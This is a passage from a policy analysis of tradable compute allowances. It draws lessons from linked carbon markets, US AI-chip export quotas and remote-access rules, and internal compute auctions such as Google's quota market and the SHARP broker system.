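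The EU's allowance trading would be harder to copy. Ten bidders can buy most of the EU's allowances without causing much trouble because thousands of plants buy from them afterwards. In an AI market, the ten largest bidders would mostly be competitors buying for themselves, since so few companies own most of the compute. A bank could sell allowances forward to Google, but it might have to buy them from Microsoft first. Inspections would be easier with so few companies, because a regulator could analyse every report in detail, which the EU's national regulators mostly don't do with thousands of plants.

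Compute also grows far too quickly for a copy of the Market Stability Reserve to work. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, compute would grow 4.6-fold in the twenty months between a count and the last auction it affects. Fixed thresholds like 833 million would soon be meaningless, so the thresholds would have to be percentages of current use. On the other hand, a surplus wouldn't last long. The EU's surplus is about a year of emissions. If AI companies had saved a year's worth of allowances and their use then grew 2.5-fold, the savings would cover less than five months.

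Carry-over is riskier for compute than for carbon. Suppose the cap is 100 units in each of two years. Demand is growing, so the last unit used is worth 150 minus total use in the first year and 250 minus total use in the second. Without carry-over, companies use 100 units each year, and the price rises from 50 to 150. With carry-over, and ignoring interest, they use 50 units in the first year, save the other 50, and use 150 in the second. The price is then 100 in both years.

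The total is 200 either way. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so it makes little difference which year a factory emits it. But if the danger from AI depends mostly on the largest training run, carry-over would let companies use 50% more compute in the second year than that year's cap allows. A regulator could limit how many allowances companies save, or make unused allowances expire. If they expired, a bank could not buy allowances this year and deliver them next year, so companies would find it harder to fix their costs in advance.

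AI work can also move abroad more easily than steelmaking. A steel plant takes years to build, and the EU can charge at the border for the carbon emitted in making imported steel. An AI company with spare chips abroad can start answering European customers from there immediately. Customs officers can't tell from an answer how many operations went into it, so a border charge would depend on the foreign data centre's records. But once a company's foreign chips were all busy, it would have to build new data centres to move more work abroad, and that would give the regulator some time to respond.

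## Trading across borders: linked carbon markets

An allowance normally counts only in the scheme that issued it. Under a linking agreement, two regulators accept each other's allowances, so a company in one region can cover its emissions with an allowance from the other. California and Québec have had such a link since 2014, and the EU and Switzerland since 2020. The EU and the UK finished negotiating one in November 2026.

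### Why linking equalises prices

Suppose two regions each issue 100 allowances a year, and each allowance covers one unit of compute. In Region A, the last unit used is worth 160 minus total use there. In Region B, it is worth 120 minus total use. Without a link, an allowance costs 60 in A and 20 in B.

If the regions link, companies in A buy cheaper allowances from B until the price in both regions is 40. By then A has bought 20 allowances, so A uses 120 units and B uses 80, and the total is still 200. Each region gains 200 from the trade, but companies in B that need to buy allowances now pay twice as much.

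Now suppose B issues 140 allowances. Without a link, companies in B would use only 120 of them even at a price of zero, and nothing would change in A. With a link, companies in A buy 40 of B's allowances and use 140 units, although A's regulator still issues only 100 allowances. Total use rises to 240, and the price falls to 20 in both regions.

Linking also reduces the revenue B loses by issuing too many allowances. If B auctions 110 allowances instead of 100, its revenue falls from 2,000 to 1,100 without a link, but only from 4,000 to 3,850 with one. A region much smaller than its partner hardly affects the price, so it can earn almost the full price on every extra allowance.

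### California and Québec

Before California could link with Québec, state law required the governor to confirm that Québec's programme was "equivalent to or stricter than" California's, according to Wright's *Enforcement and Withdrawal under the California–Quebec (and Not Ontario) Cap-and-Trade Linkage Agreement*. Both governments issue allowances that each cover one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, use the same registry and hold joint auctions. They also discuss changes to their reporting and trading rules before making them.

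California and Québec did not have to match all their rules to link their carbon markets. In both places, a company that misses a deadline owes four allowances for each one it is missing. If it still doesn't pay, California can fine it $25,000 per missing allowance, while Québec deducts the debt from its next free allocation. The difference matters little because both penalties cost much more than buying allowances on time.

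Companies can carry allowances over for years. In July 2026 they still held about 270,000 allowances dated 2013, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). The joint auctions have a single minimum price, which is the highest of the regions' own minimums after currency conversion, according to Torys' *Ontario Joins Linked North American Carbon Market* (2018).

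The minimum price has mattered because the market has had a large surplus of allowances. *Overallocation in the California-Québec carbon market* (2024) estimated that the joint cap wouldn't constrain emissions until 2030. In February 2026, allowances sold for the minimum, US$27.94. California then removed 118 million allowances from its 2027–2030 budgets, according to IETA's *North American carbon markets enter a new chapter* (2026), and the November auction price was $32.88.

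Québec's companies have been net buyers since 2015. To cover their 2023 emissions, they used about 9.6 million more Californian allowances and credits than California's companies used from Québec, according to Québec's Ministère de l'Environnement (2024). For 2018, the difference was 9.7 million, about a sixth of Québec's cap that year.

Companies can't see which government issued an allowance, so the governments use their shares of the total supply to estimate how many allowances crossed the border. The ministry's *Accounting Mechanism for Article 8 of the Linkage Agreement* gives an example in which California supplies 180 allowances and Québec 60. If companies surrender 120 in California and 32 in Québec, a quarter of the 120, or 30, count as Québec's, and three quarters of the 32, or 24, count as California's. Québec has therefore exported a net 6 allowances. Each government needs this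 figure to avoid claiming the other's emission cuts towards its own target.

### Ontario joins and leaves

Ontario joined California and Québec's linked market on 1 January 2018, which brought the combined cap to 553.7 million allowances, 136.4 million of them Ontario's. In June it elected a new government that had promised to scrap the scheme. Premier-designate Doug Ford confirmed the plan on 15 June, and California and Québec immediately blocked trade with Ontario's companies. On 3 July Ontario revoked its rules and banned all trading. A departing member was supposed to "endeavour" to give twelve months' notice and leave at the end of a compliance period, but Ontario did neither.

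By then, California and Québec accounts held 13,186,967 more allowances than the two governments had issued. The extra allowances had come from Ontario. Cancelling them would have punished companies that had bought them in good faith and couldn't tell where they came from. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 17 § 95943*, California therefore kept Ontario allowances valid if companies in California or Québec had held them on 15 June.

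That protected the buyers, but the cap would have been 13.2 million allowances too high. California therefore retired 11.3 million of its own and Québec 1.8 million. Together, these were worth nearly $200 million at the auction price of about $15. California spread its share evenly over allowances dated 2021 to 2030, so the correction took years.

Ontario's companies did worse. They had spent C$2.8 billion on allowances and now had nowhere to sell them. The province's cancellation law compensated only some of them and barred lawsuits against the government. It also cancelled Californian and Québec allowances in Ontario accounts.

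ICAP's *Ontario revokes cap-and-trade program regulation* points out that Ontario was likely to be a large net buyer, so its exit would add to the surplus in the remaining market even with correct accounting. Wright thinks linking agreements should make it harder to leave, but acknowledges that this might deter governments from joining. According to von Kaenel's *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets* (2026), California and Québec have since signed an agreement with Washington State, and all three aim to link in 2027.

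### The EU and Switzerland

Switzerland's carbon market is less than 1% the size of the EU's, so Switzerland did most of the adapting. It added aviation to its scheme and lowered its cap at the same yearly rate as the EU. Its fine didn't have to match the EU's exactly, and is 125 francs per missing tonne, compared with €100 before adjusting for inflation. Swiss companies still owe the missing allowances after paying the fine. Both sides already let companies carry over unused allowances.

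The two registries stayed separate, and engineers had to build a connection between them. Transfers began in September 2020, nine months after the agreement took effect. At first, companies could make them only on a few fixed days.

Swiss allowances cost several times as much as EU allowances in 2014 but were cheaper by late 2018. After the two markets were linked, the Swiss price closely followed the EU price. The Swiss market is so small that its companies could buy or sell as much as they needed without noticeably changing the EU price.

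Talks to link the Swiss and EU carbon markets took nearly nine years, according to CFP Energy, a trading firm. Energy Advice Hub notes that a Swiss referendum on free movement with the EU delayed them. A compute agreement could also stall over unrelated disputes.

### The EU and the UK

The UK left the EU's carbon market at the end of 2020 and started its own. On 20 November 2026 the two sides announced that they had agreed to link the markets from 1 January 2028. They have not yet published the legal text, and both still have to ratify it.

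The National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems* describes the main terms. The UK will keep setting its own cap, but below an annual limit. It will apply the EU's trading rules at the same time as the EU does, and it can comment early on new ones. The governments will connect their registries, and bidders from either scheme can bid in both sides' auctions. Companies can carry existing UK allowances into the linked market.

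From 2031 the limit will be 7.1% of the allowances the EU issues, according to Mint's *EU Close to Deal to Link UK Carbon Market After Brexit Split*, citing unnamed sources. The EU has reason to want a limit. In July 2023 the UK unexpectedly announced that it would release 53.5 million more allowances over four years, equal to about half a year's emissions. This helped push the British price down, according to IISD's *Why Linking EU and UK Emissions Trading Systems Is a Win–Win*. In a linked market it would have lowered the EU's price too.

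The UK will also drop its minimum auction price, now £28. If it kept the minimum and the EU price fell to the equivalent of £20, British companies would buy EU allowances and the UK's auctions would sell nothing. California and Québec avoid this problem because they auction together at a shared minimum.

UK and EU allowance prices have moved closer before allowances from one market can be used in the other. When the UK and EU promised in December 2025 to finish the talks by their next summit, British allowances rose 5% and the price gap narrowed by 11.5% in a day, according to S&P Global's *UK carbon prices rally 5% on pledge to finalize linking negotiations* (2025). Traders can buy a British allowance now and hold it until 2028, when it should be worth as much as an EU one. On the day of the deal, an EU allowance cost about $90 and a British one $79, according to *What are the UK and EU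 carbon markets* (2026). Part of the remaining gap may reflect the risk that the link falls through.

Linking with the EU's carbon market will probably make allowances more expensive for British companies, though exporters should avoid the EU's border charge. Either side can suspend the link if the other breaks the rules, but must give 18 to 30 months' notice to end it. Those terms are much stricter than Ontario's. A future British government could still leave, and the leader of the opposition wants to abolish the carbon levies.

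### Exchange rates, import quotas and border charges

A region that doesn't fully trust its partner's cap can accept the partner's allowances at a discount. In the earlier example, A might require two of B's allowances for each unit of compute. It could also set a quota, such as 10 imported allowances a year. If B issues 140 allowances, the results are:

| | Use in A | Use in B | Total use | Price in A | Price in B |
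|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 100 | 120 | 220 | 60 | 0 |
| Full link | 140 | 100 | 240 | 20 | 20 |
| Two for one | 120 | 100 | 220 | 40 | 20 |
| Import quota of 10 | 110 | 120 | 230 | 50 | 0 |

The quota protects A better, since use there can't exceed 110 however many allowances B issues. But companies that get to import under the quota pay almost nothing for allowances worth 50 in A. A could auction the import rights and collect that gain itself.

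The exchange rate keeps trade open, but companies in A still use 20 units more than A's cap. If trade reverses and one of A's allowances covers two units in B, each allowance sold from A to B raises total compute by one unit. A should therefore apply the discount only to imports.

A region can use a border charge when another region has no cap or very cheap allowances. If allowances cost 40 in A and 10 in B, A can charge 30 per unit of compute on AI services that companies sell from B to customers in A. Companies then save nothing on allowances by moving that work to B. But the charge doesn't apply when they move to B to train a model or serve customers outside A.

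Border charges can also divert trade to another country. A British trade body found an apparent flood of potentially high-carbon cement into the UK after the EU introduced its charge, according to The Construction Index's *UK and EU link emissions trading*. The UK's own charge doesn't start until January 2027.

### When regions could trade compute

Both regions would need a fixed cap. Under Bornstein and Bedi's output-based allocation, companies could gain extra allowances and sell them to the other region. A percentage limit like the UK's 7.1% would suit compute better than a fixed number, because it would rise and fall with the partner's cap.

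The regions would also have to count compute in the same way. If A required 8 allowances for an hour on the newest chip and B required only 3, companies would move their newest chips to B, where the same allowances would cover more hours. The regulators would have to update these chip weights together, probably every year.

Each regulator would have to trust the other's inspections, because failing to record 10 units of use has the same effect as issuing 10 extra allowances. Penalties need to be high enough in both places, though they don't have to be identical. If the only penalty in one place is a fine below the market price of an allowance, companies there will pay the fine and sell their allowances to companies in the other.

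Looser carry-over rules also spread across a link. If allowances expire each December in A but not in B, a company in A can sell its spare ones to a trader in B and buy them back in January. A would have to refuse old allowances from B or accept that its own no longer expire.

The agreement should also settle what happens if a region leaves. Notice should be longer than a compliance period, allowances already sold abroad should stay valid, and the departing region should withdraw an equal number of its own. A government that wants to leave may ignore that last duty, so its partners could hold some of its allowances as a deposit.

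Even a well-designed link between rivals might be unwise, because governments care a lot about who has compute. The US would be unlikely to welcome a trade that let Chinese developers train larger models, even if total compute stayed the same. Links between allies and links that cover only inference are more plausible, but they may add few new traders because the same large companies own data centres in many countries.

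### Whose compute is it?

If an American company uses chips in Sweden to answer a customer in Japan, three countries could each claim that the compute falls under their own cap. Carbon regulators have faced a similar question with flights. The UK counts flights from Britain to Europe, according to ICAP's *Comparer les systèmes*, and the EU counts the flights back. Each flight needs allowances in only one scheme because both sides go by the place of departure.

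The simplest rule would be to assign compute to the region where the chips are located. Inspectors can visit a data centre, and the rule works for training, which has no customer yet. If a company splits a training run between two regions, each region can count its own part, but the two would have to share records to notice that the whole run exceeded a size threshold. The main weakness is that companies can put new chips in a region without a cap.

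Going by the customer's location would remove that incentive for consumer services. But customers can hide where they are, and as with a border charge, the regulator would depend on foreign records. Going by the location of the parent company's headquarters would cover a company's chips everywhere, and American chip export rules already consider where a buyer's parent is headquartered. But companies could move their headquarters, and under a cap the regulator would also have to decide whether rented chips count as the cloud provider's or the client's.

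Two regions that link their markets must use the same rule for where compute is counted. If region A counts it where the chips are and region B counts it where the customer is, a company that uses chips in A to serve customers in B owes allowances twice, while one that uses chips in B to serve customers in A owes none. Both regions could count compute where the chips are and also require parent companies to report their compute worldwide, which would show whether they were moving it to places without a cap.

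## Export limits on computing power: quotas that cannot be traded

US export rules depend on both where AI chips are and where the company using them is headquartered. In January 2025 the US government announced quotas on the chips most countries could import, but it dropped them before anyone had to comply. In November 2026 it limited how much computing power data centres abroad can provide to Chinese companies. Neither rule lets anyone sell unused quota.

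### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set the 2025 quotas.

The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the UK, could import as many chips as they wanted, with some conditions. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and to 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed To Protect American* (2025).

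Each other country was allocated a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise this by up to 100% if a country's government promised to protect the chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *The Parting Blow* that the allocation was the same for every country. India could import no more than Iceland, though it has more than 3,000 times as many people.

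Three other routes didn't use up a country's allocation:

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| National authorisation | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal authorisation | 7% of the company's total compute in any one country outside the allied group | depends on the company |

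Small orders needed no licence, so thirty separate companies could together have imported more in one year than the country's allocation for three years.

The authorisations were for data-centre companies that met strict security rules. A company with a national authorisation could eventually have installed more than six times as many chips as the host country's allocation allowed, and several such companies could operate in the same country. BIS wanted the small country allocations to push companies into accepting the security rules.

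Only companies from the US and allied countries could get universal authorisations. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the US and at least 750,000 in the US and allied countries combined. It could have put up to 70,000 in any single country outside those countries.

The national authorisations also set a cap designed to grow eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the recent growth of AI compute worldwide. BIS chose the figures to keep each company's chips in a country about twelve months behind what the most advanced training would need. The country allocations had no built-in growth.

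### Who could use up a country's allocation

BIS would have filled the allocations in the order it granted licences, normally approving applications until a country reached its limit and then refusing the rest. Each application had to include a purchase order for the chips, and licences generally lasted one year, so a company couldn't easily reserve quota for chips it might want later.

Foreign companies could also use up a country's allocation. If a foreign cloud company without an authorisation got a licence to install 40,000 H100s in a country, only 10,000 would be left for everyone else until the end of 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that if such a company later got a national authorisation, it would have its own allocation and stop drawing on the country's.

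### Why nobody could sell quota

A country's government could not auction or sell its allocation because it didn't own it. The 790 million TPP was just the point at which BIS would start refusing licences. Each licence allowed an exporter to send a particular order to a particular country. Companies with authorisations could use their chips only at their own approved sites, and needed separate permission to transfer them to anyone else. The exception for small orders did not cover distributors or transfers within a country.

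A company could sell its chips with permission, but it was paid only for the hardware, not for the quota. When chips were resold, moved or broken, they stopped counting towards the allocation, and the quota they had used went to the next company that applied for a licence.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*. As a result, nobody knows which countries would have run out of quota or what companies would have paid for more.

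### From buying chips to renting them

An older restriction stayed in force. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 that confirms this.

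But Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips moved to Southeast Asia, where data centres sold computing power to customers in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that capacity rented abroad, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, makes up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train advanced models. It calls these figures illustrative. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

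On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. The rule restricts remote access to advanced chips, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS decides each case separately and doesn't give the five countries quotas, so a Malaysian company can't tell in advance how many chips it will be able to import.

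### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre outside the US if it knows that the data centre gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

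TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s all year, using 6.1 million GPU-hours, and stay below the limit. Renting 2,000 for a week would exceed the limit but use only 336,000 GPU-hours.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network. Two separate sites that each provide 500 H100s to a Chinese company are both below the limit, but if the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP requires a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as a single pooled resource.

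Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether a data centre operator must combine the computing power it rents to unrelated customers. For example, three unrelated Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each from the same data centre would have 14.2 million TPP between them.

The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, not to all the capacity a Chinese company rents. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without taking any of them over the limit. The chips could answer customers' requests but would be much less useful for training one large model. If the company connected the sites for training, they might count as a linked group. Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 separate sites to spread out everything they now rent, so this loophole is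 probably too small to replace most of that capacity.

### Checking the customer's customer

Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 5,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Beijing. The data centre exceeds the limit even though no customer in this chain is in China, because the rule covers indirect access and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

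A chip supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It also has to keep records of what it learns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Brokers who keep their clients' names private will find it hard to work under these rules.

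The checks also cover what customers do with the compute. If a French company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or simply provides it with a model, that can count as access for the Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information.

The duties continue after the chips arrive. A data centre that bought its chips a year ago needs a licence if it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that putting the American chips inside a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule.

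Data centres that already provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then isn't enough. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year and has become much slower at processing them. This is also a risk for banks, because a data centre that loses its main tenant may not be able to repay its loans. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) advises companies that finance data centres to review those data centres' customers.

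### Where the rule may leak

Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, needs no licence. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. Recommending videos is a large part of ByteDance's business. The exemption doesn't cover AI that generates content, but an inspector would need detailed records to tell whether a chip was ranking videos or training a chatbot.

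The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the US, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Intermediaries may also hide who their customers are. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

ChinaTalk's model suggests that every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay the country's most advanced compute by a bit more than a month, as of the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by a little over five months. How much the rule stops depends heavily on BIS, which has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

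The rule might also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill that would have expanded its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 restriction already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely.

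### The fall in rental prices

Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began looking for American ones. They were trying to broker their spare capacity into the US, said Ronit Jain, head of Liquid Compute, a startup building a compute exchange, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Liquid Compute's index for Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

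The timing fits with the rule having pushed prices down, and the displaced compute could be large enough to have had that effect. If the world's AI compute kept growing at its recent rate after January 2026, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent would be about 4% of the total by November. That compute would be a larger share of the rental market, because the biggest companies use much of their compute themselves.

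But the B300 price was already falling in October, after rising from $4.55 a year earlier. BIS also released the rule more than halfway through the period between the two November readings. Prices could have kept falling because new chips arrived or customers wanted less compute. Most existing Chinese contracts could continue until February, so any early effect may have come from operators expecting to lose customers. Liquid Compute, which publishes the index, also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to compute prices.

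Comparing prices in Asia and the US would be a better test. If B300 prices fell by 12% in Asia and 4% in the US over the same weeks, something specific to Asia probably caused the difference. The comparison could still understate the rule's effect, because Asian operators selling to American customers would push down US prices too.

### What trade between two countries would require

Suppose the AI Diffusion Rule were in force and let countries trade their quotas. Country A has used its whole quota and wants another 10,000 H100s, while Country B has used only a fifth of its own. B could sell A the 158 million TPP it needs. A's quota would rise to 948 million TPP and B's would fall to 632 million, so their combined quota would stay the same.

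BIS would first have to let someone own the quota. Country B's government could then sell it directly, or auction it to companies that could resell it. BIS would also need a registry to subtract the quota from country B before adding it to country A. BIS could build on its public table of how much quota each country had used, but that table listed licences rather than owners.

The quota would also have to be a firmer right. If the extra chips were worth $20 million to A but there were a 30% chance that BIS would refuse the licence, A would pay at most $14 million. Quota that expired at the end of 2027 would lose value quickly as that date approached.

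BIS would have to change how it counted used chips. If B's companies shipped 10,000 old H100s to A, the chips would stop counting against B's quota. Unless BIS added them to A's total, B could import 10,000 new ones and the two countries would together have more compute than their quotas allowed.

The free alternatives to buying quota would be the hardest problem. A company that could get an authorisation for up to 320,000 H100s wouldn't pay for quota to install 10,000. The main buyers would be companies that couldn't or didn't want to meet the security rules. BIS could fix this by counting every company's chips against the country's allocation, but companies would then have less reason to accept the security rules.

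The 12 million TPP limit in the 2026 rule would be even harder to trade because there is no cap on the total. Every new data centre outside the US would come with another 12 million TPP to sell. If a hundred data centres with no Chinese customers sold their unused limits to one site, that site could provide about 76,000 more H100s to a Chinese company.

### The security case against trade

Export limits are meant to control who has compute and how much they can bring together. If twenty countries sold their whole allocations to one buyer, total compute would stay the same, but the buyer could build a cluster of a million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, compared with two months for the 50,000 H100s in a single allocation.

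Trading quotas could also send chips to the buyers BIS most wants to exclude. A company that can buy chips legally might pay $2,000 for the quota to import one more. A front company for a banned buyer might pay $10,000, because the buyer's main alternative is smuggling. A high bid, which in an ordinary market is a good reason to sell, could therefore be a sign that the bidder is acting for a banned buyer.

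The US would also lose bargaining power. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government that wanted more chips had a reason to promise to protect them better. If it could buy quota from a neighbour, it might not make that promise.

BIS could reduce these risks by approving every trade and limiting how much quota each country could buy. But a government that BIS trusted enough to approve as a buyer could probably have had its allocation doubled for free, so it would need to buy quota only if it wanted more than about 100,000 H100s.

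## Shared computing: internal quota auctions, brokers and banks

Organisations that share computers among many users have experimented with markets in computer time since the 1960s. Typically the owner gives each user money or credits to bid for time, and sometimes users can also sell time to one another. Few of these markets lasted, but they are the closest thing to a trial of tradable compute allowances.

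### Bidding for time on one machine

In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on an early computer, the PDP-1. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) reports that users got different amounts of money to bid with, depending on their projects' importance, and learned how to bid over time.

A user with more tokens gets better access but doesn't always go first. For example, a major project might get 30 tokens a day and a student 10. The project can outbid the student for the afternoon, but if it spends 25 tokens doing so, it has only 5 left and the student can buy the evening for 6.

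Sutherland's auction also avoided the swings in computer use that often came with monthly schemes. Compute allowances that expire every December could cause similar swings, because firms would hurry to use whatever they couldn't sell.

### Google's quota auction

Google later tried the idea on a much larger scale. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google's engineering teams traded quotas. A quota is a long-term limit on the processors, memory or disk space a team can use in one cluster (a group of connected machines). Google had previously charged fixed prices for these resources. Some clusters were crowded while others had plenty of room, and managers couldn't easily tell which teams could move.

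Google gave each team "budget dollars" to buy quota from the company or from other teams. Teams could also sell quota they didn't need. One auction had around 100 bidders and 100 pools, where a pool is one resource in one cluster, such as the memory in cluster 3. Stokely and colleagues don't explain how Google divided the budget dollars among teams. The split matters a lot, because a team with a small budget can be outbid even if its work is valuable.

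Processors are useless to a team without memory and disk space in the same cluster, so teams bid for bundles. A team might bid at most $500 in total for 40 processors and 160 gigabytes of memory in cluster 1, or the same bundle in cluster 2. It gets one complete bundle or nothing. A team can also combine a sale and a purchase in one bid, which lets it offer to move from one cluster to another.

Google set the starting price in each pool according to how full the pool was:

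starting price = cost × weight

The weight is above 1 in an overused pool and at most 1 in an underused one. It rises much faster as a pool nears full use, so the price difference between pools that are 80% and 99% full is far bigger than between pools that are 15% and 40% full. The second difference is smaller because Google had no reason to push teams from one underused cluster to another.

After collecting the bids, Google ran a simulated auction. In each round, a program picked the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team at the current prices, or dropped the team if that bundle cost more than the team's limit. It then added up supply and demand in every pool and raised the price wherever demand was higher. The bigger the shortage, the bigger the increase, up to a maximum. The rounds continued until no pool was short, and all the winners in a pool paid the same price per unit.

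### A small auction by hand

Take two clusters, East and West, where a unit is a server with its memory and disk, and costs $10. East is nearly full and has a weight of 1.5, so its starting price is $15. West is mostly empty and has a weight of 0.8, so its starting price is $8. Google has 10 free units in East and 20 in West, and five teams bid:

| Team | Bid | East $15, West $8 | East $16, West $8 |
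|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy 10 in East for up to $250 | Buys in East | Buys in East |
| B | Buy 10 in East for up to $170 | Buys in East | Buys in East |
| C | Buy 10 in either cluster for up to $140 | Buys in West | Buys in West |
| D | Move 10 from East to West for a gain of at least $80 | Stays | Moves |
| E | Buy 10 in East for up to $155 | Buys in East | Drops out |
| | **Balance in East** | 20 short | 0 |
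| | **Balance in West** | 10 spare | 0 |

At the starting prices, three teams want 30 units in East and only 10 are for sale. Team D would gain only $70 by moving, so it stays. The program raises the East price to $16. Team E drops out because 10 units now cost $160, and D moves because its gain has reached $80. Supply now equals demand in both clusters, so the auction ends.

A and B pay $160 each, C pays $80 and D receives a net $80. Nobody at Google had to know that D could move cheaply or that A badly wanted to stay in East.

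The procedure has some flaws. If two teams would each pay up to $1 for the last unit, both want it at $1 and neither wants it at a higher price, so it goes unsold. The auction is certain to end if each team either only buys or only sells. Bids like D's can keep it running forever in unusual cases, which Stokely and colleagues consider contrived. The program also accepts the first set of prices that works, even if another set would create more value for the teams.

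### What happened at Google

Google ran six auctions over several months, and prices rose in the crowded clusters. Most teams that bought quota bought it in underused clusters, and most teams that sold quota were leaving overused ones. Some large teams sold their quota in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, because moving would have meant reworking their software.

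Teams also learned to predict prices. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. The average gap was more erratic, at 6%, 21% and 2%, partly because some sellers asked for very little and relied on competition to get them a fair price. The share of trades that went through was 59%, 88% and 50%, with no steady improvement.

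Stokely and colleagues report large improvements in how fully Google used its machines, but give no figure. They also don't test whether an auction was necessary. The starting prices already made crowded clusters more expensive, and fixed prices set the same way might have moved many of the same teams.

As price differences grew, some teams looked for ways to profit by trading between auctions. Google redesigned its budgeting process, partly to discourage hoarding.

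A regulator could copy the all-or-nothing bids, so that a developer wouldn't end up buying only some of the permits it needs for a large training run. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because Google controlled the machines and could stop a team from using more than its quota.

### SHARP: brokers who can promise too much

PlanetLab was a network of research machines that many institutions shared. By July 2003 it had 160 machines at 65 locations. Before a conference deadline in March 2003, demand was so heavy that researchers struggled to find free machines or get stable results. *SHARP* (Fu, Chase and colleagues, 2003) proposed letting sites trade their machines through brokers.

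In SHARP, a site gives a broker a ticket, a digitally signed claim to a number of machines for a set period. The broker can split the ticket and pass the parts on to users or other brokers. A user exchanges a ticket at the site for a lease, which guarantees the machines unless something breaks. Fu and colleagues compare this to exchanging an airline ticket for a boarding pass.

A broker can issue tickets for more machines than it has. Say a broker holds a ticket for 100 machines and issues three tickets for 50 each, promising 150% of what it holds. If one user never shows up, the other two get all their machines and none are wasted. If all three show up, the site accepts the first two tickets and rejects the third. It sends the third user a signed rejection along with the two earlier claims, which prove that the broker promised too much. The user can ask the broker for compensation or show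 the proof to someone else, such as a service that rates brokers.

SHARP can also identify which broker in a chain has oversold. If the broker passes 50 of its 100 machines to a reseller, and the reseller issues two tickets for 30 machines each, the site rejects the second ticket even if the site has machines free. The proof identifies the reseller, because the reseller's users have claimed 60 machines against its 50, while the broker is still within its 100.

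Fu and colleagues tested SHARP on 41 PlanetLab machines. One site with 50 units of capacity gave tickets to two brokers, and most requests went to the same broker. When each broker had tickets for 25 units, the busy one ran out while the other had plenty left. Raising demand from 50% to 150% of the site's capacity increased use only from 46% to 57%. When each broker had tickets for all 50 units, use kept rising with demand, although the site had to reject some tickets.

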